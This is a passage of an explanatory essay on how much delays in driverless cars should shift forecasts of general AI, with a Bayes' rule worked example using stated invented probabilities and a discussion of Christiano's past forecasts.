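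An AI that could replace an employee would probably have to do several of the kinds of work in the table, and when it arrives might depend on the kind with the least room for error. So Karpathy's forecast of a decade could still be right, even though AI has already solved problems that researchers did not expect it to solve until the 2050s.

### How much should one case count?

Self-driving is easy to remember because the promises were public and the failures were expensive, but in other cases AI has progressed faster than experts expected. A reader of Brooks recalled that in 2014 experts thought a computer that could win at the board game Go was at least ten years away. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Whether forecasters expect more general AI to arrive early or late will depend on whether they choose Go or driving as the reference class.

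The companies developing driverless cars had so much in common that their many missed dates count as little more than one independent case for a forecast about AGI.

Bayes' rule can show how much that case should change a forecast:

new odds = old odds × P(late cars | AGI soon) / P(late cars | AGI not soon)

Suppose someone initially puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 50%. The next table uses invented probabilities of driverless cars being late in each situation.

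| Chance of late cars if AGI is soon | Chance if it is not | New probability of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 44% |
| 45% | 90% | 33% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

To fall all the way to 10%, the forecaster would have to believe that self-driving cars were very unlikely to be late in a world where AGI was close. That is hard to defend, because driving needs quick reactions and extreme reliability, and Christiano points out that tasks people find easy, such as perception, can be harder for machines than science. Lowering the forecast by 5 to 20 percentage points seems more reasonable.

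Christiano later decided that he should have given his bet on ten cities a 30–40% chance instead of 60%, but thought 10% would have been just as unreasonable. His next forecast was fairly accurate. In July 2023, his median estimate for when driverless rides would be available in ten of the 50 largest US cities was January 2026, about two and a half years away, and Waymo probably reached ten within nine months of that date.

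He also gave roughly a 30% chance to "transformative AI" by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts would have. The self-driving delay had made him only slightly more cautious, because his other AI forecasts had overestimated progress about as often as they had underestimated it.

His experience is also a reason not to conclude from the delay that insiders are always too optimistic. The three people he had talked to who worked on self-driving cars thought his 50% estimate was far too high, whereas the AGI researchers he most respected thought 30% by 2033 was too low. Those researchers could still be wrong, but the boldest dates for driverless cars came largely from executives, and many engineers never believed them.

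The self-driving case deserves much more weight in forecasts about a specific product that must act alone and cannot undo its mistakes, such as a household robot or a medical system that treats patients without a doctor. For these products, multiplying a company's promised wait by two or three would be sensible. Even that may be too little, because the ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 come only from late driverless services that eventually arrived.
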